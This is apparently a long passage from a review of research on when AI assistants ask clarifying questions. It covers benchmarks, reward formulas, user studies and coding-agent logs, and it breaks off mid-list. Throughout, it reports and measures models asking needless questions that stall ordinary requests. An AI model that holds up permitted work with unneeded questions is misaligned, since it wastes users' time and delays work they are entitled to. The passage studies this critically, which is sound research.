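*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, which scores a whole conversation against what a good strategy would have earned. Each request has several possible meanings and comes with a list of details that distinguish them. For example, a request about Fort Amsterdam could refer to any of several forts with that name. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. Software matches each question to a detail on the list, and a simulated user replies.

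The reward for a conversation is

R = U − C − P.

U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. C penalizes every token the assistant writes. P sums penalties for events such as asking a question that matches nothing on the list, asking after the meaning is already clear, or failing to answer before the turns run out. A reference planner, which works directly with the list of meanings and details, shows what reward was achievable. Regret is the planner's reward minus the model's. Normalized regret is regret divided by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer, so 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than answering at once.

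Suppose that there are two equally likely forts, that each message costs 0.03, and that a wasted question incurs a penalty of 0.10 (the last two numbers are invented):

| What the model does | Average reward | Regret | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which country, then answers | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, asks again needlessly, then answers | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Answers at once | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
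| Asks something irrelevant, then guesses | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.28 |

The score falls when a model answers too early, because such answers are wrong half the time, and when it asks a needless question, because of the deductions for asking it. The same score can therefore be used to compare a hasty model with one that stalls.

These are some of the results on factual questions:

| Model | Right meaning | Questions | Reward | Normalized regret |
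|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.274 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1 but asked almost one more question per conversation. The added penalties cancelled nearly all the benefit of asking, so Scout did about as well as a model that answers immediately. K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong.

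K2-Think V2's low score comes more from the length of its messages than from its questions. Its token charge alone averaged 4.58, more than four times the reward for a right answer. At GPT-4.1's average charge per message, its reward would be around 0 instead of −4.2. That would still be the lowest in the table, because the model averaged four questions and incurred heavy penalties.

Ta and colleagues also tried two additions to the prompt. One was an example conversation in which the assistant asks one specific question and then answers. The other was a short explanation of when to ask and when to answer, with good and bad examples. Without either addition, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 1.07 questions and found the right meaning 71.1% of the time. With the example, it asked 0.95 questions and found the right meaning 69.3% of the time. With the explanation, it asked 1.01 questions and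 found the right meaning 71.5% of the time, and its normalized regret fell from 0.75 to 0.71. For Llama 4 Maverick, normalized regret fell from 0.74 to 0.73 with the explanation and hardly changed with the example. Both additions helped a little, but neither brought a model close to the planner.

On product searches, none of the three models tested did clearly better than answering at once. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalized regret of 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. Grok asked an average of 2.9 questions and would have scored far higher by recommending a product immediately. Some of this loss again comes from long messages, but most of the models' questions evidently were not worth asking.

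RegretBench can detect a needless second question but not a needless first one on a clear request, because all its requests are ambiguous. Ta and colleagues dropped requests with one dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for, because asking for clarification would be unnatural. Those requests would have made good controls. The benchmark also treats every meaning as equally likely, so an immediate answer is right at most half the time. Real users more often mean the obvious thing, so a clarifying question would be worth less to them than these scores imply.

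### Assistants without special training

The models in both benchmarks are general assistants, so over-asking isn't confined to models trained to ask. But both tests explicitly offered them the choice of asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) simply gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA to answer, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In a separate test, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

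| Model | Judges ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judges clear questions ambiguous | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

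Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity but don't act on it. They suggest that training discourages models from expressing uncertainty because it rewards answers that people rate as helpful.

The models recognize ambiguity less reliably than this conclusion implies. GPT-4o judged 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell the two apart. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would have done so unnecessarily on more than half of the clear questions. They tend to answer anyway, which spares users the unnecessary requests but also produces wrong guesses.

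The models asked few clarifying questions, and not always where they were needed. Haiku asked for clarification on clear questions as often as on ambiguous ones, and on 5.3% of the rewritten versions that spell out a single meaning. When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages, its ask rate fell to 0.5% on clear questions but only to 2.4% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie emphasize that the passages reduced asking overall, but the passages also made Haiku's questions better targeted.

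The study covers older models, and the exact versions of its Claude models are uncertain because one table labels them as 4.5. Its ask rates are still far below GPT-5.2's 97% on unclear tool tasks, and differences in the requests and models can't easily explain the whole gap. The invitation to ask probably explains much of it. In the study by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, a prompt to ask likewise led an untrained model to question 43% of complete requests. General assistants seem to answer by default and over-ask when told they may ask, while the training rewards described in earlier sections can build over-asking into the model.

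### Needless for one model, useful to another

So far, a question has counted as needless if the request was clear. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that whether a question is needless also depends on the model. In their example, a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. It was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows both answers needs to find out which film the user means, but one that knows only the 2016 cast has no need to ask, because it would give the same name whatever the user replied.

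They call the set of all correct answers world ambiguity and the set that a particular model can give model ambiguity. To connect meanings with answers, they define a valid clarification as a rewritten question that meets these conditions:

- It has exactly one answer.
- That answer is also a correct answer to the original question.
- Two rewrites count as the same clarification if they lead to the same answer.

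Each correct answer therefore corresponds to exactly one clarification, provided that some rewrite expresses it. This means the number of meanings a model can handle equals the number of correct answers it can reliably give. If that number is zero, the model should decline to answer. If it is one, the model should answer, and if it is two or more, the model should ask a clarifying question.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates this count without access to the model's internals. The model lists possible answers six times. For each answer, it writes a question that should lead only to that answer, then answers the new question ten times. The method keeps an answer if at least six of the ten attempts produce it. On 100 questions with a single meaning, CircleClar found exactly the right set of answers for 84% with GPT-5.5 and 67% with Qwen3-30B. Some errors may not involve extra answers, so the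 rule would trigger needless clarifying questions for at most 16% and 33% of the 100 questions, respectively.

A more capable model may therefore need to ask about facts more often, because it knows more of the possible answers. In practical tasks, it can need to ask less often. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical bug fixes in *LHAW* without asking, and 71% when it could ask. Sonnet solved 45% without asking and 48% when it could. Asking for the missing details was worthwhile for GPT-5.2, but the option to ask gave Sonnet little benefit, perhaps because Sonnet rarely used it.

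This contrast is probably exaggerated. GPT-5.2 solved all the other bug fixes without asking, which suggests that its own failures determined which tasks were labeled outcome-critical. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, and the model could have succeeded on a second attempt without asking.

The rule for factual questions also has a weakness. A model that knows only the 2016 film will confidently name Johansson to someone who means the 1967 one. Suppose that both films are equally likely, that a wrong answer costs L and that a question costs c. Answering at once earns 0.5 − 0.5 × L on average. If the model asks first, it can answer or admit that it doesn't know, which earns 0.5 − c. Asking is therefore better when

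0.5 × L > c.

The clarifying question is indeed worthless if mistakes carry no penalty, but it can be useful if a wrong answer is worse than none, even though the model can give only one of the answers. The rule also depends on the model being unable to look anything up. With a search tool, it could find the cast of either film once the user said which one they meant.

### Where the labels come from

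A model's over-asking rate is only as reliable as the labels on requests and questions. Human annotators labeled AmbigQA, and Tang and colleagues found many errors in their labels. The annotators marked a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software as ambiguous because the answer was different in earlier years. They also marked "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, although it only asks for two facts. Other entries leave out valid meanings or give wrong answers.

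Tang and colleagues therefore built a corrected set of 100 questions, 96 of them from AmbigQA. With GPT-5.4 mini, CircleClar's overlap with the reference answers was 74% on the corrected set and 47% on the original. They attribute the gap mostly to annotation errors, though the corrected questions may also be easier.

Labels based on removed text avoid some of these problems because the designer knows what the complete request contained. They don't show whether the missing text mattered, so *LHAW* adds trial runs. In AM-Bench, a model helped write the unclear versions, and Huang and colleagues reviewed them.

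Most of these studies use a judge model to assess the questions themselves. Huang and colleagues checked their judge's labels against the records of the runs, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* also validates its judge. But *LHAW* reports no rate of agreement with people for its flags, nor do Su and Cardie for their classification of replies, or Tang and colleagues for their judgments of whether two answers match. Ta and colleagues avoid a judge for the final score, but they acknowledge that their software may sometimes mark a useful question as matching nothing.

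Su and Cardie's results allow one check of their judge's consistency. The judge labeled whether each reply refused, asked for clarification, answered, or only answered. A reply that answers without refusing or asking has only answered. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, the judge found no refusals, no clarifying questions and answers in 99.5% of replies, yet it marked only 93.4% as having only answered. Its labels contradict one another in about 6% of cases, which is more than any ask rate it reported. Errors of that size would not overturn the finding that these models rarely ask, but they might account for differences of one or two percentage points between models.

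## What questions cost the people who answer them

*Ask Less, Ask Better*, from October 2026, tries to measure how much trouble needless questions cause the people who answer them, which a count of those questions doesn't show. Its measure, called attention cost, rises with the number of questions, how hard they are to read and how easily the agent could have avoided them. People who compared pairs of conversations mostly agreed with its rankings, and whether a question was needed mattered more to them than its length. Limiting finished models to one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36 to 73%, but the agents lost a fifth to a half of what they gained by asking. There is less evidence from people who use assistants for their own purposes, and none of it shows how many leave because they are asked too many questions.

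### A charge for needless questions

In the study's main tests, agents handle requests to a shop, an airline and a phone company, and look for products on behalf of a shopper. A simulated user starts with a general goal and gives details only when the agent asks. The cost of each question is

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10),

where r is its readability, from 0 to 20, and v is its value, from 0 to 10. A judge model gives both scores. It sees the conversation up to the question, but not the reply or the outcome. To get a high value, a question must ask for something that the task needs, that the user can supply, that isn't already in the conversation and that the agent can't look up.

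Suppose that an agent asks, in a slightly clumsy sentence, for an order number that the customer has already given. If the judge scores the question 15 for readability and 2 for value, it costs

1 + 0.25 + 0.8 = 2.05.

A clear question about a size the customer hasn't mentioned might score 18 and 9, for a cost of 1.2. In a simple count, the two questions are equal. Under Sun and colleagues' effort grades, both could even be low effort, because the user knows both answers.

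Unlike in the break-even rule, a needless question here also has a higher price than a useful one.

The penalty for asking applies per message, not per question, and about half of the messages in conversations without a limit contain more than one question. Combining questions lowers the readability score, but asking two in one message still carries a smaller penalty than asking them in separate messages. Requests that the company's rules require, such as proof of identity, carry no penalty, although agents make more than three of them per conversation.

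### Which conversations seemed more tiring

The researchers gave two professional annotators 120 pairs of conversations, each pair from the same model working on the same task. Without seeing the cost scores, the annotators chose the conversation that seemed more tiring overall, then the one with the more burdensome questions. The table shows how often they picked the conversation with the higher attention cost, leaving out ties.

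| Pairs | More tiring overall | More burdensome questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of questions | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Different numbers of questions | 62.5% | 90.8% |

When the conversations had different numbers of questions, the more demanding one had more. The annotators nearly always found its questions more burdensome, but they found the whole conversation more tiring only 62.5% of the time, not far above chance. One possible reason is that a useful question saves the user trouble later by preventing a mistake by the agent, but the study doesn't test this.

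Among pairs with equal numbers of questions, ranking by the judge's value scores alone matched the annotators' overall choices 73.6% of the time, almost as often as ranking by the full cost. Ranking by readability matched 57.3% of the time and ranking by the questions' word count 56.7%, and either result could be chance. A question's value plausibly matters more than its length, because a long question can move the task forward, whereas answering a needless one achieves nothing. A needless question also often shows that the agent has ignored what the user said. Users of CollabLLM and PPP likewise complained about having to repeat themselves.

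But the choice of pairs made any effect of readability hard to detect. In the pairs with equal counts, the researchers required a cost difference of at least 0.5, and most of that difference came from value, where the typical gap was 0.70, compared with only 0.10 for readability. The conversations in each pair also had to be similar in length. The test therefore supports an extra penalty for needless questions, but it doesn't show that long or confusing ones are harmless.

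The annotators were also reading conversations they had not taken part in. A reader can take in a request for an old receipt in a second, but the customer has to find the receipt and decide whether to carry on, while still waiting for a refund. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest larger studies in which participants talk to the agents and report their own effort and fatigue.

Even as a test of readers' impressions, it checks only the order of the costs. The researchers capped the two extra charges at 1 each before collecting any judgments, and the test doesn't show that a question with a cost of 2.05 is 1.7 times as tiring as one with a cost of 1.2.

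### Limiting finished models

Most of the penalties described so far shape a model during training. *Ask Less, Ask Better* instead limits how many questions eight already trained models can ask. The prompt states the limit. Once an agent reaches it, the software blocks further optional questions and tells the agent to continue with sensible defaults.

These are averages over the eight models and four kinds of task, with reward on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column, which can be calculated from the two before it, shows how much reward the agents gained for each unit of attention cost added since the row above.

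| Limit | Gain from asking that remains | Attention cost | Task reward | Added reward per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0% | 0 | 35.4 | – |
| One | 49% | 1.19 | 42.3 | 5.8 |
| Two | 71% | 2.13 | 45.4 | 3.3 |
| Three | 80% | 2.84 | 46.6 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 100% | 4.42 | 49.4 | 1.8 |

The paper's main result is that the limits preserve 86 to 94% of the task reward. This is correct but makes the limits look more effective than they are, because an agent that can't ask anything already earns 72% of that reward. The second column better shows what the user loses. The first question helps far more than the later ones, which is good evidence that unrestricted agents ask many questions of little use.

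A customer who has to confirm an address twice probably doesn't care whether company policy required the second confirmation. If one also counts the requests that company rules require, at one unit each, a limit of one question reduces the burden on customers by 38% instead of 73%, and a limit of three reduces it by 17% instead of 36%.

On the shopping tasks, a limit of three questions increased the attention cost by 10%. A limit can't make an agent ask more, so the researchers attribute the increase to the prompt that mentions it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, hardly asked shoppers anything until its prompt included the number of questions allowed, and its reward then rose by about 3 points. The invitations to ask in *LHAW* had a similar effect, except that here the extra questions were useful.

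How often a model asks is a poor predictor of how much it gains. On the phone company's tasks, with no limit set, GPT-4.1 sent an average of 5.7 messages with questions and earned 5.5 points more than when it couldn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra sent 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. Across all four kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit of attention cost, and no other model gained more than 3.3.

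### Which questions to drop

A limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones. The researchers compared it with a prompt to ask sparingly and concisely, a gate that estimates each question's value, and a review of each question against a memory of the conversation. The last two rows of the table average the results for limits of one, two and three questions.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Judged value of questions (0–10) |
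|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Limit | 44.7 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Limit and memory review | 43.9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The prompt lowered the attention cost by 16% and the reward by 2.4 points. A limit of three questions lowered the reward by about the same amount, 2.8 points, but saved more than twice as much attention.

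The gate adapts Dong and colleagues' method. It approves a question if the reply is expected to raise the probability of the model's leading interpretation of the request by more than 0.27. The gate slightly increased the attention people had to give to questions. In a sample of its decisions, the best available question passed the threshold 82% of the time, so the gate stopped few questions. It also delivered some rejected questions when the model kept proposing them.

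The gate's threshold was too low, and its estimates were also uncorrelated with the judge's value scores among the questions it approved. The researchers then added a strict version of the gate to three GPT models that already had a question limit. These agents asked about as many questions as before, but earned 4.6 points less than agents with only the limit and the same attention cost.

This gate probably fails because it measures how much a reply would reduce the model's uncertainty, not how useful the reply would be. Learning a customer's favorite color can settle which of several interpretations is right without changing which order the agent should cancel. Dong and colleagues' own version accounts for the value of the actions that follow, so these results don't count against it. The results do show that a model's probabilities may be too unreliable for deciding which questions to ask.

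The memory review is a second call to the same model before a question reaches the user. The reviewer reads the user's exact words so far, a summary of what the agent has found with its tools, and the number of questions left. It can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. At the same limit, adding the review lowered the attention cost by another 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. The reward was not clearly different from that of an agent with a limit but no review and the same attention cost.

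The reviewer removed 20% of the questions that the judge scored 4 or below, but only 5% of those the judge scored 8 or above. Without the memory, it removed good and bad questions at similar rates. In a follow-up test of GPT-6 Astra on the phone company's tasks, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line fell from 36% when the reviewer had no memory to 18% when it could see more of the recent conversation, and to 1% when it had the word-for-word record. Repetition is what real users complain about most clearly, so this is probably the most useful result for anyone building an assistant.

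The reviewer also blocked questions it shouldn't have. On the shopping tasks, it treated the options listed on a product page as if the shopper had chosen them. It could block a question about waist size because the page showed which sizes were available. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked on these tasks concerned something the shopper had not yet revealed. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper, the reward for three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

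Judged value can't reveal this kind of mistake because it covers only the questions the agent asks. Shoppers in these tests had about seven unstated requirements each, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them. With the review, the share fell to 23%. An agent can therefore ask only good questions and still miss most of what the user wants. Bundled messages or vague questions might bring out more, and simulated shoppers don't get tired of answering them.

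### When a user prefers the quieter agent

Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The study calls this λ, the valuation of attention. If R is the task reward and A the attention cost, the user wants the highest value of

R − λ × A.

Two agents are equally good for the user when λ equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their costs. Between no limit and a limit of three questions, this break-even valuation is

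(49.4 − 46.6) / (4.42 − 2.84) = 1.8 points per unit.

The result for the other two limits is similar, so the researchers put the break-even valuation at about 2 points per unit, or 0.02 on a scale where full success is 1. If every task either succeeds or fails, a user with this valuation would accept one more failure in fifty tasks to avoid one unit per task. The clumsy question about the order number counts as 2.05 units, so for this user it is as bad as raising the chance of failure by about 4 percentage points, which is close to the value of 0.05 in the first worked example.

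The table of limits also shows what other users should prefer, if they deal with an average model:

- Below about 1.8 points per unit, no limit is best.
- Between 1.8 and 3.3 points, a limit of two is best.
- Between 3.3 and 5.8 points, a limit of one is best.
- Above 5.8 points, the agent should ask nothing beyond what the company requires.

The best limit also depends on the model. At a valuation of 3 points, GPT-6 Astra does best with a limit of three questions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Agents that ask well should be allowed more questions. But setting a separate limit for each model improved the average result by only 0.9 points over the best common limit, so a company that uses one limit for all its models loses little.

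Nobody has measured λ for real users. The annotators said which of two conversations was more tiring, but they didn't say how many failed tasks they would accept to avoid the more tiring one. The number people would accept must also vary with the stakes of the task.

The valuations also depend on the simulated user's instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers replaced their own instructions with the benchmarks' original ones, and the attention cost without a limit on questions fell by 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 24% for GPT-4.1. Limits still saved attention, but the benefit of the memory review was less consistent. With a limit of one question, the review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points under the researchers' instructions but lowered it by 2.5 points under the original ones. The researchers say that neither set of instructions is known to be more realistic.

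### Search engines that ask questions

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment in which people answered a search system's questions to help it find a product. They were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, far more than the limits in the customer-service tests. But they continued only if the questions were relevant and well chosen, and they stopped once they had found the product.

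About 17% of the users' answers were wrong. Such errors lower the threshold in the break-even rule. With c = 0.05 and an error rate of 0.17, the model should ask only if its best reading has less than a 78% chance of being right. If users never made mistakes, the threshold would be 95%. The 78% figure assumes that one answer settles the matter and that the model accepts every answer as correct, so the true threshold is probably between the two. Still, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* is right to conclude that researchers should stop assuming that users answer every question, and that their answers are correct.

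In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested how poor questions affect a search. They gave 89 participants tasks such as planning a trip to Bellevue in Washington, and showed clarifying questions above the search results. One good question was which Bellevue the person meant, with several listed. A poor one was what the person would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

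Poor questions led to worse searches and lower satisfaction. After seeing one, people also explored the search results less, even when the next question was good. A good follow-up question repaired some of the damage to their results and satisfaction. Showing only the good questions worked best, giving better results in less time than always showing a question. These findings show that a poor question can continue to do harm after the user has dealt with it, which a fixed penalty per question in training does not account for.

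In another experiment, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (*Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, 2023) found that middling questions also made people's searches worse, and that asking no question may be better than asking a middling one. A small penalty that removes only useless questions would leave the middling ones.

Participants in both experiments did tasks that the researchers had written. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) instead uses logs from a live search engine, where people were looking for things they wanted. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a clarifying question than across the search engine overall. The paper cautions that this comparison isn't fully representative. People choose whether to use the question, and are presumably more likely to do so when it is good, so we can learn little from the figure about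 those who found it annoying and ignored it.

Users can also ignore a question more easily in a search engine, because the results are on the same page. When a chatbot asks a question instead of answering, the user has nothing else to read. A poor question in a chat is therefore likely to be worse for the user than these experiments suggest.

### Coding agents in everyday use

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

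The reasons for stopping give some idea of how necessary the questions were. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to get passwords or other access in 12%. Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Only the user can provide a password, but an agent could run some of the tests itself, and it doesn't need to offer a choice between approaches if the user has no preference. Sun and colleagues would grade a request to run a test as high effort. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic didn't measure how many stops users found worthwhile.

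Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In some of these cases, Claude may have needed to ask a question first. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. Asking too many questions wasn't among the common reasons, but this is weak evidence that users don't mind it, because they can't interrupt an agent that has already stopped to ask a question.

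Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, report a much lower rate of asking. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. After roughly 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

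Baumann and colleagues call it surprising that their rate of asking differs from Anthropic's. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for approval and access. The users also differ. Programmers who publish their logs are early adopters, and the most common type of user in this dataset knows exactly what they want and corrects the details. Their requests may leave less to ask about.

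Baumann and colleagues argue that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to ask for guidance. The pushback is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a question can't prevent an ordinary programming mistake. Still, there is so much pushback that if even one correction in fifteen concerned something an agent could have asked about, agents would have missed as many questions as they asked. In everyday coding, under-asking therefore looks like the bigger problem, even though similar agents over-ask in tests that invite questions.

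None of these studies measures how many people abandon an assistant because it asks too many questions. *SWE-chat* can't, because its logs don't capture abandoned sessions. As an illustration, Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and counted as complete failures. They don't estimate the actual share, or how many people left because of the questions.

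The missing number, the share of users who leave when questioned, could change how much a model should ask. If it is one in ten, d in the break-even rule is 0.10, and at c = 0.05 a question is worth asking only if the model's best reading has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If it is one in a hundred, the threshold is 6%. A company could measure it by randomly assigning users different question limits and recording how many finish their tasks and how many come back.

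## Answering under a stated assumption instead of asking first

When a clarifying question would bother the user, a model can instead say which interpretation it is using, do the work, and let the user correct it. This is usually better than asking when a mistake is easy to notice and fix, but it is a bad idea when a mistake is hard to undo. In one benchmark, GPT-5.4 took about half as many turns on factual questions when it answered straight away as when it was told to clarify everything first, and it was slightly more accurate. But that benchmark's simulated user catches every wrong assumption, and nobody has measured how often real users do.

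### The price of a correction

A model that gets an unclear request can ask a clarifying question, guess silently, give several answers, or state an assumption and proceed. Giving several answers works well if each is short, as with the two Harry Potter dates earlier, but writing two versions of a 20-page report isn't practical.

A question takes up the user's time whether or not the model's best reading was right, while a stated assumption costs much only when it is wrong. Let r be the price of correcting it, which includes reading the wrong answer, explaining the mistake and waiting for a new version. If the user always notices the mistake, proceeding earns 1 − (1 − p) × r on average, and asking still earns 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when

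(1 − p) × r > c.

Suppose a user wants an email declining an invitation, and the model is 70% sure it should be informal. If the model is wrong, the user types "more formal, please" and gets a new draft in seconds, so r, the harm of a wrong guess relative to the benefit of a successful request, might be 0.1. Now suppose a user says "Pay Anna's invoice", and the model is 98% sure which of two Annas the user means. Recovering a payment from the wrong person could take weeks, so r might be 20.

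| Request | Chance of a mistake | Price of correcting it, r | Average loss from proceeding | Price of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Make a payment | 2% | 20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The model should write the email without asking and ask about the payment, even though it is far less sure about the email. With these values, it should ask about the email only if its doubt exceeds 50%, and about the payment if its doubt exceeds 0.25%. Under the basic break-even rule, without corrections, it would have asked about the email and not the payment.

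Stating the assumption doesn't help when the model sends a payment, because the money has gone by the time the user reads "I assumed you meant Anna Kovač". The model could instead prepare the payment and wait for approval. The model is still asking a question, but the user can answer it with one click.

### OpenAI's guidance

OpenAI gives advice on this choice in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the February 2025 version titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under this guidance, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question, as in the formula but without numbers. It may do better to state an assumption than to ask something trivial.

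OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also gives an example of a harmful misunderstanding, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant starts deleting files. If the assistant instead moved the files into a folder and told the user where they were, the user could quickly undo it. The same unclear request can therefore justify either asking first or acting on a stated assumption, depending on what the model is about to do.

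Users and developers can override guideline-level defaults, so a bank could require its assistant to ask before every transfer. Publishing a guideline also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on 46 statements from the spec, with an OpenAI model as the judge, and the answers complied about 76% of the time. That average covers subjects as different as refusals and optimism, so compliance with this guideline could be much higher or lower.

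### A test that counts wrong assumptions and bad questions

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure mistakes in both asking and assuming. They use three kinds of ambiguous request: factual questions from AmbigQA, questions that a model has to turn into database queries, and requests for charts. For each possible meaning of a request, they write the shortest list of preferences that distinguishes that meaning from the others. If the request is about the performance of senior staff, one preference might be that "senior" refers to age, and another might be the minimum age.

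The simulated user can reveal only what is on this list. If the model asks about a preference or proposes an answer that conflicts with one, the user states that preference. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when the answer fits the list, or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues then count three kinds of mistake:

- A wrong assumption is a preference that the user had to correct because the model hadn't asked about it.
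- A repeated question asks about something that the model has already asked or the user has already settled.
- An irrelevant question asks about something that isn't on the list. Early in the conversation it counts as only a fraction of a mistake, because the model still knows little about what the user wants. For a request with two meanings, it counts as half a mistake before the user settles the ambiguity and as a full one afterwards.

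A conversation is clean if it contains none of these mistakes. A useful question isn't a mistake, so this measure, unlike the break-even rule, doesn't penalize asking in itself.

The table compares GPT-5.4 under three sets of instructions. The first doesn't mention ambiguity. The second tells the model to clarify every ambiguity and make no assumptions. The third, called DisPO, consists of rules based on the mistakes in 600 earlier conversations.

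| Requests | Instructions | Correct | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Factual | Clarify everything | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Factual | DisPO rules | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| Database | None | 66.2% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
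| Database | Clarify everything | 61.7% | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Database | DisPO rules | 68.7% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts | None | 69.5% | 1.83 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts | Clarify everything | 70.1% | 2.30 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
| Charts | DisPO rules | 69.3% | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

Without instructions about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 almost always answered first and made about one wrong assumption per conversation. It still needed fewer than two turns on average, while even a perfect questioner would need two, one to ask everything and one to answer. This result follows from the formula, because a wrong assumption in this test adds about one turn, as a question does, so r is about equal to c. Since (1 − p) × c can never exceed c, the model should never ask if only the number of turns matters.

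The instruction to clarify everything removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions on factual and database questions. But it also led to one to two repeated questions per conversation and about as many irrelevant ones, and accuracy fell by 4 to 5 percentage points.

The DisPO rules produced the most clean conversations on all three kinds of request, with gains of 8 to 12 points over no instructions, well above the variation of about 3 points between repeated runs. Dutta and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other strategy is at least as good on every kind of mistake and better on one. This is a weak distinction, because the instruction to clarify everything also meets that standard by producing the fewest wrong assumptions. The DisPO conversations were also slightly longer than those without instructions, so whether they are better for the user depends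 on whether a wrong first answer is more annoying than a good question.

The comparison also somewhat disadvantages GPT-5.4 without instructions, because the other two prompts stated that the requests would be ambiguous. Every request in the test was ambiguous, so the effect of those prompts on clear requests is unknown.

The benchmark also doesn't show whether stating an assumption helps. The prompt for factual questions tells the model to mention its assumptions, while the prompts for database queries and charts forbid explanations. In both cases, the software checks only the answer, and the simulated user corrects an unstated assumption as reliably as a stated one.

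### How models ask and assume badly

From the conversations, Dutta and colleagues compiled a catalogue of recurring failures. Most of the repeated questions came from a model that couldn't let a subject go:

- It splits one ambiguity into ever finer questions. A user explains that "why" referred to ability and not to motivation, and the model then asks which kind of ability, and so on.
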